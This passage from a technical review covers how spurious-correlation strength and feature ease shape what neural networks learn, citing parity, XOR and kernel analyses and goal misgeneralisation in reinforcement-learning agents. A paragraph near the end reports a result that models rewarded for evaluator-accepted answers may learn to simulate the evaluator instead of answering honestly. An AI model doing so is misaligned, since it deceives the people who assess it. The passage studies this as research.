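In the experiments, the time needed to learn the intended feature changed little until p reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Parity took longer still to learn when p was above 0.9. But with an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even at p = 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the threshold arises because the shortcut has the larger gradient only when p is high enough, and because gradient descent has more trouble undoing a strong shortcut. The first reason can't account for a threshold near 0.8 if the two degrees are far apart, since in the 21-bit example the shortcut's gradient becomes the larger one at p = 0.52. The leftover gradient offers a simpler explanation. In the table above, the number of steps needed rises only from 1 to 1.6 between p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, but from 1.6 to 25 between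 p = 0.8 and p = 0.99. The curve has no break, but on a chart it would look much like a threshold.

Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays in learning the intended feature. This also fits the calculation, because a network calibrates a simple shortcut sooner and then spends more of its training with a reduced gradient for the intended feature. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature slowed learning substantially.

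With limited data, the delay lowers accuracy. Qiu and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 staircase examples, with a shortcut of degree 10 and an intended feature of degree 14. Its accuracy on balanced data was 78% after training at p = 0.9 and 88% at p = 0.5. The gap was larger for images that combined a cat or dog (the intended feature) with a car or truck (the shortcut), with accuracy of 69% after training at p = 0.95 and 85% at p = 0.5. In the parity task with limited data, many runs never learned the intended feature well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

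In the parity task, the network followed the shortcut almost completely before it made progress on the intended feature, as the illustration assumes. In the staircase task, it learned both features at once, so the formula 4p(1 − p) is at best a rough guide there. This overlap in learning is also a problem for repair methods that assume networks learn shortcuts first.

### Separate neurons and a lasting shortcut

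When Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual neurons, they found that the network had split into two parts. Some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut's bits early in training and kept them. The neurons that later learned the intended feature had not gone through this early growth.

Part of their theory explains why the first group did not switch. Under their simplifying assumptions, a neuron receives no gradient towards the intended feature if its weight on every shortcut bit is larger than its weights on all the intended bits combined. Such neurons take up capacity, so a very small network might never learn the intended feature.

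A similar split appeared in networks trained on images. Using the Waterbirds dataset, researchers retrained the last layer once to identify the bird and once to identify the background. The first version relied on 135 neurons and the second on 72, with only six in common. The comparison covers only the last layer, and the two tasks may still share much of the computation in earlier layers.

Learning the intended feature did not necessarily remove the shortcut. At high p, a probe could still decode the shortcut from the network's activations long after the network had learned the intended feature, but at p of about 0.6, the shortcut faded as training continued.

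The loss function helps to explain the difference. Suppose the network gives the intended feature a score of g_c and the shortcut a score of g_s. The scores add up when the features agree and partly cancel when they disagree, so the average loss is

$$p\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(g_c+g_s)}\right)+(1-p)\ln\!\left(1+e^{-(g_c-g_s)}\right).$$

For any fixed g_c, setting the slope of the loss with respect to g_s to zero gives the shortcut score with the lowest loss. With no intended feature (g_c = 0), this is the calibrated score, ln(p/(1 − p)). As g_c grows, the best shortcut score falls towards half that value, from 2.20 towards 1.10 at p = 0.9 and from 0.41 towards 0.20 at p = 0.6. The shortcut becomes less important relative to the intended feature, but its best score never reaches zero. A network with these scores can label every cow on sand correctly and still be less confident about those cows than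 about cows on grass.

The same formula shows that the slowdown eases as the network becomes more confident about the intended feature. The ratio of its gradient to that of an equally confident network at p = 0.5 rises from 4p(1 − p) towards the square root of that number. At p = 0.9 it rises from 36% towards 60%, and at p = 0.99 from 4% towards 20%. The slowdown is therefore greatest early in training, when the network has learned little besides the shortcut.

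### A proof for a two-bit rule

These calculations assume that the network has already learned the shortcut and split into two parts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes training from random initialization without that assumption, for one very simple task.

Each input has d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits are the same or different (exclusive-or, or XOR), so the intended feature is a parity of degree 2. The third bit is the shortcut, which has degree 1, and the rest are noise. The network has two layers, and SGD trains both layers at the same time on new examples.

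Qiu and colleagues use λ for the strength p, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar use it for the share of counterexamples, 1 − p. A strength of p = 0.9 is therefore λ = 0.9 in the first paper and λ = 0.1 in the second. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use p for the number of neurons, but all figures here use p for strength.

Their proof divides training into three phases, whose lengths depend on d and on the learning rate η, the number that scales each step.

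- Phase Ia is very short, lasting about √(log d / d)/η steps. Each neuron has an incoming weight on the shortcut bit and an outgoing weight to the network's output. These start at random and may have opposite signs, in which case the neuron's output counts against the shortcut. By the end of the phase, gradient descent has brought the two signs into line in every neuron.
- Phase Ib lasts about (log log d)/η steps. With matching signs, a larger weight on the shortcut bit leads to a larger gradient, which increases the weight further, so the weight grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow at a rate proportional to their size, but they get a much smaller initial boost, by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of this phase, the network's output follows the third bit on almost every input.
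- Phase II takes up most of the training. The network is now confident on examples that fit the shortcut, so these contribute little gradient. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights falls exponentially as the network's confidence rises.

The main theorem is that if the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on counterexamples. This holds after roughly the number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

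We can see where the condition comes from by looking at Phase II. At each step, the weight on the shortcut changes by an amount proportional to

$$p-\sigma(\bar\gamma),$$

where γ̄ is the average score that the network gives the shortcut and σ converts it into a probability. Growth stops when σ(γ̄) = p, which is the same calibrated score that the log-odds rule gives. The proof follows training until γ̄ is about log log d. At that point the network still gives a probability of about 1/log d to the label that the shortcut opposes. If counterexamples are rarer than that, the network is underconfident in the shortcut, and its weight on the shortcut keeps growing.

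The theorem therefore covers a period in which the network is still learning the shortcut, and it does not rule out the network learning XOR with more training. It also gives no cut-off for real datasets, because it describes a limit and leaves out the constants. The value of 1/log d is 0.22 for 100 bits and 0.07 for a million, but this does not make p = 0.78 a boundary for inputs of 100 bits.

### When the strength stays constant

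If d grows while p stays fixed, the shortcut's score eventually passes the calibrated value. The shortcut's weight should then start to shrink, which would weaken the suppression of XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations with 100 bits, ten neurons and batches of 5,000 examples.

In a run at p = 0.9 that illustrates the three phases, the shortcut dominated and the XOR weights remained small. When counterexamples were more common, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons started to learn XOR around step 500. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified every example correctly, including the counterexamples. As in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, different neurons handled the two features and the shortcut did not disappear completely.

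LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. They support it with a calculation for a single idealised neuron that has already calibrated the shortcut. Its XOR weight overtakes its shortcut weight at time

$$\tau=\frac{\ln\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2p(1-p)\,\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where w₀ is the starting XOR weight and τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor 2p(1 − p) in the denominator is the leftover gradient from the first illustration. Setting w₀ to 0.01 gives the following times.

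| p | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 404 |

The formula gives a finite time at every p below 1, which is consistent with Qiu and colleagues seeing eventual success at 0.99. It is less useful at low strengths because the calculation ties the neuron's outgoing weight to its shortcut weight, which is close to zero when p is close to 0.5. The formula therefore implies that XOR grows very slowly when there is hardly any shortcut to compete with, but the opposite happens in real training. A full proof for constant strength remains open.

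### What kernel analyses add

Studying extremely wide networks also makes the mathematics manageable. Their weights barely move during training, so their outputs change almost as a linear model's would. A fixed function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use this approach to compare how quickly the two features start to develop. They assume that each feature has its own set of weights and summarise how strongly the network responds to it in a single number, β_c for the intended feature and β_s for the shortcut. At the start, every example contributes equally. All the examples support the intended feature, so its initial speed is β_c/2 at any p. For the shortcut, the counterexamples cancel out an equal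 number of other examples, which leaves a speed of

$$\frac{\beta_s(2p-1)}{2}.$$

A stronger correlation therefore makes the network learn the shortcut more quickly. The network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature if β_s(2p − 1) is larger than β_c. This happens at any p above 0.75 if the network responds twice as strongly to the shortcut as to the intended feature, and at any p above 0.55 if it responds ten times as strongly. When it happens, the loss on counterexamples rises at first while the loss on the other examples falls.

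Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a standard image network, ResNet-50, as it trained on Waterbirds. The network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone. This agrees with the theory but does not test the inequality, because they do not measure β_c or β_s.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a kernel to analyze linear networks both during and after training. The data form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. The kernel splits the network's output into patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with its own learning speed. The network learns patterns aligned with large clusters faster. When p rises, the clusters that fit the shortcut get larger, so the network learns their patterns sooner.

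Large clusters can also keep more influence once training has finished. Suppose that the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, and that the network minimises squared error. Its final weight on a cluster's direction is then

$$\frac{\pi}{v+\pi},$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. In the running example, cows on grass have a share of 0.475 and cows on sand 0.025. If v = 0.1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If v = 0, both weights are 1, and the sizes of the clusters make no difference. Since these are the weights of the best linear fit, training for longer would not make them more equal.

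This result qualifies the explanation by Puli and colleagues, who attribute shortcut reliance to cross-entropy training's tendency to favour solutions with small weights. Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance also appears under squared error, which lacks this tendency, and can persist when a penalty keeps the network's outputs small. They conclude that the tendency towards small weights is not the only cause.

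Lim and colleagues' evidence from larger networks is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA matched the kernel's fastest patterns better than the true labels did. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions on test images, so some match was expected. They also point out that moving a cluster further from the origin speeds up learning but reduces the final weight, so a feature's learning speed does not always predict its eventual influence.

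### Comparing the results

The analyses agree closely about the start of training. The factor 2p − 1 appears in the parity formula and in Fazla and Hashemi's kernel model, and in the XOR proof the shortcut's early growth is proportional to p − 1/2, which is half that factor. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor grows by less than a quarter, from 0.80 to 0.98, while the leftover gradient falls to about a ninth of its value. In this range, a stronger correlation affects training mainly by slowing the intended feature rather than by speeding up the shortcut.

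Qiu and colleagues found that networks eventually learned the intended feature at p = 0.99, while LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy on counterexamples tends to zero. The two results are compatible because they concern different stages of training and treat p differently. Qiu and colleagues held p fixed and trained until the network succeeded. In the theorem, p approaches 1 as the inputs get longer, and training stops at about the time when the network would have learned XOR without a shortcut.

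Both results also depend on a constant supply of new examples. With a fixed training set, a network can memorise the few counterexamples, which removes the remaining gradient before the network has learned the intended feature. The linear model that Puli and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples did this at p = 0.9. A network that eventually succeeds at p = 0.99 with unlimited data may therefore still fail on an ordinary, fixed dataset with the same correlation strength.

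The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, a common alternative to SGD, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient need not mean a small step. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares the two methods on the staircase task at p = 0.9, with an intended feature of degree 8 and a shortcut of degree 1. To measure how well each network represented the two features, the researchers retrained its last layer. The correlation for the intended feature was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam, while the correlation for the shortcut was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam.

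They found that Adam had a smaller advantage in the final predictions on images that paired a digit, the shortcut, with a car or truck. At p = 0.95, worst-group accuracy was 1% with SGD and 14% with Adam. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links higher learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts. The step counts in the tables above therefore apply only to plain gradient descent.

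Most of this theory covers small or idealised networks and synthetic data in which the two features occupy separate parts of the input. In a photograph, the animal and its background share edges, colours and lighting, and a network may use the same early layers for both. The XOR theorem also requires more than (log d)⁵ neurons, or about 2,000 for 100 bits, but the simulations used 10 or 50.

Pretraining may be the most important difference from practice. Qiu and colleagues were surprised to find that pretrained image networks were largely insensitive to the shortcut's strength and complexity. On Waterbirds, networks trained from random weights failed to learn the bird features at all. A pretrained network already computes many features of animals, so it may only have to give them more weight, whereas an untrained network has to build them while the shortcut reduces the gradient.

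## When an easy shortcut beats a more accurate feature

Pretraining can change which feature a network relies on even when p stays the same, because it makes some features easier to compute. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate the influence of a feature's predictivity from that of its availability. *Predictivity* is the share of training examples on which the feature gives the right label, so the shortcut's predictivity is p. *Availability* is their term for ease of extraction.

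They also describe availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than statistics alone would predict. This description would be circular if the model's reliance on a feature were the only evidence of its availability, so a fair test needs a separate measure of how easy the feature is to use. An earlier study found such a measure in untrained networks.

### What an untrained network can already extract

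Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They attached linear probes to the upper layers of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Even when the networks had random weights, the probes could decode all three features better than chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

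Training networks to classify one feature while the other two varied independently made that feature easier to decode. The other two became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy for them stayed above chance.

When two features agreed on every image, so that either one gave the right label, the networks did not represent them equally. Colour could be decoded nearly perfectly when paired with shape, and shape was much easier to decode than texture when those two were paired. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

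To measure reliance directly, Hermann and Lampinen used a simpler task with strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer can compute, and the other half encoded a hard feature that requires XOR. The hard feature matched the label on 90% of the examples, while the easy feature matched it on a fraction p that varied from 0.5 to 1. At low p the networks relied on the hard feature. As p rose they shifted to the easy one, and at p = 0.8 they already relied on it more, even though it was still less accurate than the hard feature.

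If the two features are independent given the label, an ideal learner would follow the hard feature whenever they conflict, because it is worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in log-odds and the easy one only 1.39. But the training set had only 256 examples. Replacing the easy rule with the hard one saves about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits in total, which may be fewer than the bits needed to describe the hard rule. The experiment shows that ease can outweigh accuracy when data are scarce, but not that it would do so with unlimited data.

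Probes could decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. They could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless. In networks trained to report both features, the easy feature dominated the activations, which closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone. The result for the hard feature differs from that of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with a digit above an item of clothing, where a probe could recover the unused feature.

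Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that how easily a feature can be extracted and how much evidence the training data provides for it together predict whether a fine-tuned language model uses it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests the same idea in reinforcement learning.

### A second feature beside a perfect one

Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on a target feature that always gave the right label, while a second feature matched it with a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, for example, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. With ten possible colours, p = 0.1 means no correlation.

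The second feature's decodability mostly stayed at its level in the untrained network or fell below it, and the size of the drop hardly depended on p. It rose slightly above that level only when p was 0.9. The researchers had expected decodability to increase with p.

Stronger correlation did not always lead to more learning here, probably mainly because the target feature predicted the label perfectly. Once a network has learned such a feature, few errors remain for the second feature to correct. In the 32-bit task, neither feature predicted the label perfectly for most values of p, so the easy one could still correct some errors, and reliance on it rose with p. Also, one experiment measured decodability and the other reliance, and constant decodability does not rule out a change in reliance.

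A model's reliance on a shortcut is therefore more likely to increase with the strength of the spurious correlation when the intended feature is noisy or too hard for the network to learn in the time available. The small rise at 0.9 would fit with networks learning intended features more slowly when p is above about 0.8.

### Varying accuracy and ease separately

Colour and shape differ in many ways besides ease, so Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set accuracy and ease independently. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the intended feature. Both numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1, with means yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and the guess is right with probability

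$$\rho=\Phi(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%.

The network does not see these numbers directly. It sees a list of 100 values,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input without changing how often it is right. The experimenters could also make a feature harder to extract by passing it through several layers of a random network, which they call nesting.

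The intended feature was right 90% of the time, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. Because they share noise, the log-odds rule for independent features does not apply. The best weights are instead proportional to

$$\mu_s-0.6\,\mu_c\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_c-0.6\,\mu_s.$$

At p = 0.85, the shortcut should get about 40% as much weight as the intended feature. At p ≈ 0.78, it should get no weight, even though it still predicts the label on its own.

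To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues recorded a model's answers ŷ, coded here as +1 or −1, on an even grid of 900 test points. They calculated

$$\left|\text{mean}(\hat y\,\text{sign}\,z_s)\right|-\left|\text{mean}(\hat y\,\text{sign}\,z_c)\right|,$$

which is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for a model that uses only the intended feature. The *shortcut bias* is this score minus the score of the ideal classifier, so it leaves out any reliance that the data justify.

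When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. Amplifying the shortcut enough made them rely more on it even when it was less accurate, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had more bias in tests where the shortcut was 64 times larger than the intended feature and p = 0.85. Nesting the intended feature more deeply similarly gave the easier feature an advantage.

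Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function (ReLU or tanh) produced a bias. A linear model can compensate for a feature that is ten times larger by making its weight ten times smaller. With plenty of data and a single best solution, rescaling a feature therefore does not change the final predictions.

Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to analyse very wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They found that such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

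$$\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c.$$

When the intended feature is right 90% of the time, the shortcut has to be 1.2 times larger at p = 0.85, 1.5 times larger at p = 0.8 and 5.1 times larger at p = 0.6. These thresholds are only a rough guide because the derivation assumes that examples vary little within each class, whereas a feature that is often wrong must vary a lot. The derivation also gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

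In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) qualify the result for linear models. They study linear regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. They prove that the penalty with the lowest error on test data distributed like the training data lies in a range where increasing the penalty also increases reliance on the shortcut. A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the penalty favors it, much as the tendency towards small weights did in the linear model of Puli and colleagues.

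The imbalance that Lim and colleagues found in linear networks is part of the best linear fit, so the same networks would have no bias by Hermann and colleagues' measure.

### Making a cue larger or easier to see

Wolff and Wolff (2022) found in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* that image networks favour features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether the feature is a shape, a texture or a colour. Hermann and colleagues took the idea of varying a cue's size from this paper. They turned their own artificial data into pictures of a circle and a square, where the circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the intended feature. When each colour matched the label 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew. With the size ratio fixed at 4, the network remained biased toward the circle even when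 the circle's colour was less accurate than the square's.

In 2026, Lim and colleagues found a similar result using a different measure of how easy a feature is to learn. They added a patch to the corner of handwritten digits, with p = 0.95, and calculated how well the patch matched the patterns that the network's kernel learns fastest. The match improved as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels. This result concerns how fast the network learns the patch rather than how much it relies on the patch.

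Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 1,200 images from Waterbirds, in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As p for the background increased, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. The ideal classifier's accuracy changed far less. They found a similar pattern in CelebA with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut.

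However, the ideal classifier in this comparison identifies every bird correctly. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 images may fail to recognise many of them, which would justify some extra reliance on the background.

Changing the background gives more direct evidence that ease matters. Hermann and colleagues divided the background into a 3 × 3 grid and removed up to eight of the squares, or converted it to greyscale. Both changes improved accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted, although p stayed the same. Blurring the background, adding noise to it or enlarging the bird also made the networks rely more on the bird, though enlarging the bird both makes it easier to see and hides some of the background. The effects also appeared when only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 was trained, although pretraining reduced the problem.

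### Harder tasks and larger models

The finding that deeper networks were more biased came from data with a noisy intended feature. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) compared noisy and clean features in networks of different sizes. Each input was a point on a plane, and the shortcut was a second variable that normally depended on the label. In a small share of the training examples, the researchers set this variable independently of the label.

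When a straight line could separate the classes, ordinary training was robust to the shortcut until these independent examples made up only about 1% of the data. At that point p was about 0.995, assuming the shortcut and label agreed on all the other examples. In a second task, the classes didn't overlap, but the correct boundary was twisted like the sails of a windmill. Networks of a given size relied more on the shortcut as the boundary became more complex, and larger networks relied on it less. In a third task, the classes overlapped, so the intended feature couldn't separate them perfectly. Here larger networks relied more on the shortcut, especially when there were few independent examples.

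A likely explanation is that extra capacity helps a network learn a complicated but reliable feature. If the feature is noisy, the network can use that capacity to memorise exceptions to the shortcut instead. This would explain why Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks, since their intended feature was wrong 10% of the time. The evidence comes from small networks and two-dimensional data, and the last two tasks used a training scheme that put the independent examples in separate batches.

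### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons

A network's architecture also affects how much it relies on easy features over more accurate ones. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer. Each feature was the parity of half the bits in a block. Longer blocks made a feature harder to learn, and flipping a bit in some examples made it less accurate.

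When trained on one feature at a time, transformers handled noise better than MLPs but long blocks worse. MLPs often memorised the noisy examples, but they could learn longer parities with more data. An MLP reliably learned the parity of 16-bit blocks from 8,000 clean examples, and it learned that of 22-bit blocks from 80,000.

Transformers gained from extra data only if they also trained for longer. When training was fixed at 10,000 steps, their test accuracy on 16-bit blocks fell from 100% with 8,000 examples to 74% with 80,000, because they could no longer fit the training set in that many steps. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, they learned 20-bit blocks from 240,000 examples.

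Paren then put two features in the same data. One had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% accuracy. The less accurate feature was wrong wherever the more accurate one was, so combining them brought no benefit. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures used the more accurate feature in every combination, as long as the transformers' training time grew with the data. This qualifies the 2020 result from 256 examples and agrees with Marty and colleagues, whose networks moved from an easy feature to a more accurate one as the training set grew.

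Several weak shortcuts caused more trouble. Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with a harder parity feature that was always right. A majority vote of the five is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training set, but most models failed to use the parity feature once it had 10 or more bits. Either architecture could learn a clean 16-bit parity from the same number of examples when it was the only feature.

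How easy a feature is to learn may not fully explain these results. Networks did best when the weak features had only 2 bits each, even though this made those features easiest to learn. In that case, they failed only when the perfect feature had 14 bits. Larger weak features also add more varying bits to the input, which makes individual examples easier to memorise. When Paren supplied new examples at every step, making memorisation impossible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse.

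The last dataset had five features, ranging from 4 bits and 60% accuracy to 12 bits and 100% accuracy. With 8,000 examples, the best transformer reached almost 78%, close to the accuracy of the middle feature alone. Nearly all the MLPs overfitted. With more data the MLPs overtook the transformers, but no model came close to 100%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The transformers also used dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorising, while the MLPs used neither. Some of the transformers' tolerance of noise may come from these techniques.

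Parity may also be an unusually favourable case. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean inputs. The transformers learned parities of a few bits but typically failed to learn random rules that also depended on only a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. When the true rule is a parity, it is also the best rule for noisy inputs, but when the true rule is random, the best rule for noisy inputs is often simpler, and the transformers learned that simpler rule. A transformer that tolerates noise will therefore not necessarily learn a noisy intended feature.

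### Strength against ease

The grid below shows which feature influences a network's answers more when the intended feature predicts the correct label for about 90% of the training examples. "Tested" means an experiment covered that combination or one close to it.

| p | Shortcut equally easy | Shortcut somewhat easier | Shortcut much easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Intended (tested) | Intended (tested) | Intended (tested) |
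| 0.8 | Intended (tested) | Depends on the data | Shortcut (tested on small datasets) |
| 0.9 | Neither (inferred) | Shortcut (tested) | Shortcut (tested) |
| 1 | Shortcut (tested) | Shortcut (tested) | Shortcut (tested) |

The first column and most of the second come from Paren's two-feature experiment, where the fixed feature was right 85% of the time. The middle cell at p = 0.9 comes from the circles and squares. The last column relies mainly on the 32-bit task, and the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues supports it at high strengths. The answer for equally easy features at p = 0.9 follows from symmetry.

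At p = 0.8 with a somewhat easier shortcut, the evidence conflicts. The kernel formula predicts that a model will favour the shortcut once the shortcut is more than 1.5 times larger than the more accurate feature, but Paren's networks used the more accurate feature when they had at least 80,000 examples. The compression theory predicts that, with enough data, networks would use the more accurate feature at p = 0.8 even if the shortcut were much easier, but none of these experiments tested that.

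The grid does not cover intended features that are always right, and the results for those are mixed. Hermann and Lampinen's image networks learned a perfect target at every strength up to 0.9, but Paren's networks often missed a perfect feature when much weaker ones were present. When the shortcut is also always right, how easy each feature is to learn can completely determine which one the network uses. Shah and colleagues (2020) paired digits with vehicles, as Kirichenko and colleagues later did, and found that networks still relied on the digit even with larger models, regularisation or ensembles (described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, 2026).

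## Full correlation and the effect of the first counterexamples

At full correlation, both features predict the labels equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute which one the network learns to its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some rules over others that also fit the data, and to chance, such as the random starting weights. Just below p = 1, counterexamples distinguish the two features, but the share needed to change what the model learns varies widely between experiments. In one language task, 0.1% (10 in 10,000) was enough, while in some simple mazes 1% was not.

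### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards instead of labels. A shortcut here is a goal that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training, and p is the share of training levels where it does.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal,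 unlike an agent that gets stuck or moves at random.

More than one shortcut fitted the training levels, and the agent's two parts learned different ones. The critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But the actor, which picks actions, had learned to "go right". When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

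In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more to it than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that had learned to reach an object of fixed shape and colour. When they tested the agents with pairs of other objects, they found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Cross shapes had the most influence and the colour black the least. Preferences between colour and shape at p = 1 therefore seem to depend on the particular objects and networks.

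Earlier training also affects these preferences. When Brown and Young trained copies of their agents on a second object, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second object lacked. If both objects were red, for example, the agent's preference for red grew stronger, and its preference for the second object's shape was weaker than it would have been without the shared colour. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. The preferences were also fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

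Full correlation is also a problem when training models to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment does not separate two goals, the agent may learn the unintended one. Suppose trainers reward a model for answers that an evaluator accepts, and the evaluator is right about every training question. Answering honestly and giving the answer the evaluator would accept then earn the same reward, so the model may learn to simulate the evaluator. The proof does not establish how often this will happen.

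### Moving the coin in some of the levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a larger share of the training levels. Randomising 2% of the levels (about 2,000 in their standard training set of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and randomising more reduced it further. At 2%, p is about 0.98, or slightly higher because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the agent's route.

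An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so as a baseline the researchers measured how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agents trained at p = 1 missed the coin less often than this, so the coin had some influence on them even though they had seen no counterexamples.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no such influence. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They then varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, rather than how often it moved. When they spread the coins over the last 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

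Counterexamples were common in training. The positions were 10% of the level apart, so if 80%, 90% and 100% were equally likely, the coin was away from the end in about two-thirds of the levels. The agents generalised surprisingly far, given that "go to the last fifth of the level" still fitted every training level.

Agents in a maze generalised less well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They also let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

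The layout of the two games may explain the difference, though neither experiment tested this. In CoinRun the agent starts at the left, so every coin is on the way to the end. An agent that goes right and picks up any coin it meets will succeed wherever the coin is. In a maze, the cheese may be in the opposite direction from the corner. Placing the cheese near the corner during training discourages going to the corner itself, but not going to that part of the maze and looking around.

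### Smaller doses in mazes

Langosco and colleagues did not test any shares of counterexamples between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three simple grid mazes. The first was another version of cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the agent could go to the dish instead. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, so an agent could do well by collecting every key. In the counterexamples, keys were plentiful, and collecting them all wasted time.

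With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% counterexamples to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 10% figure is five times the percentage that worked in CoinRun.

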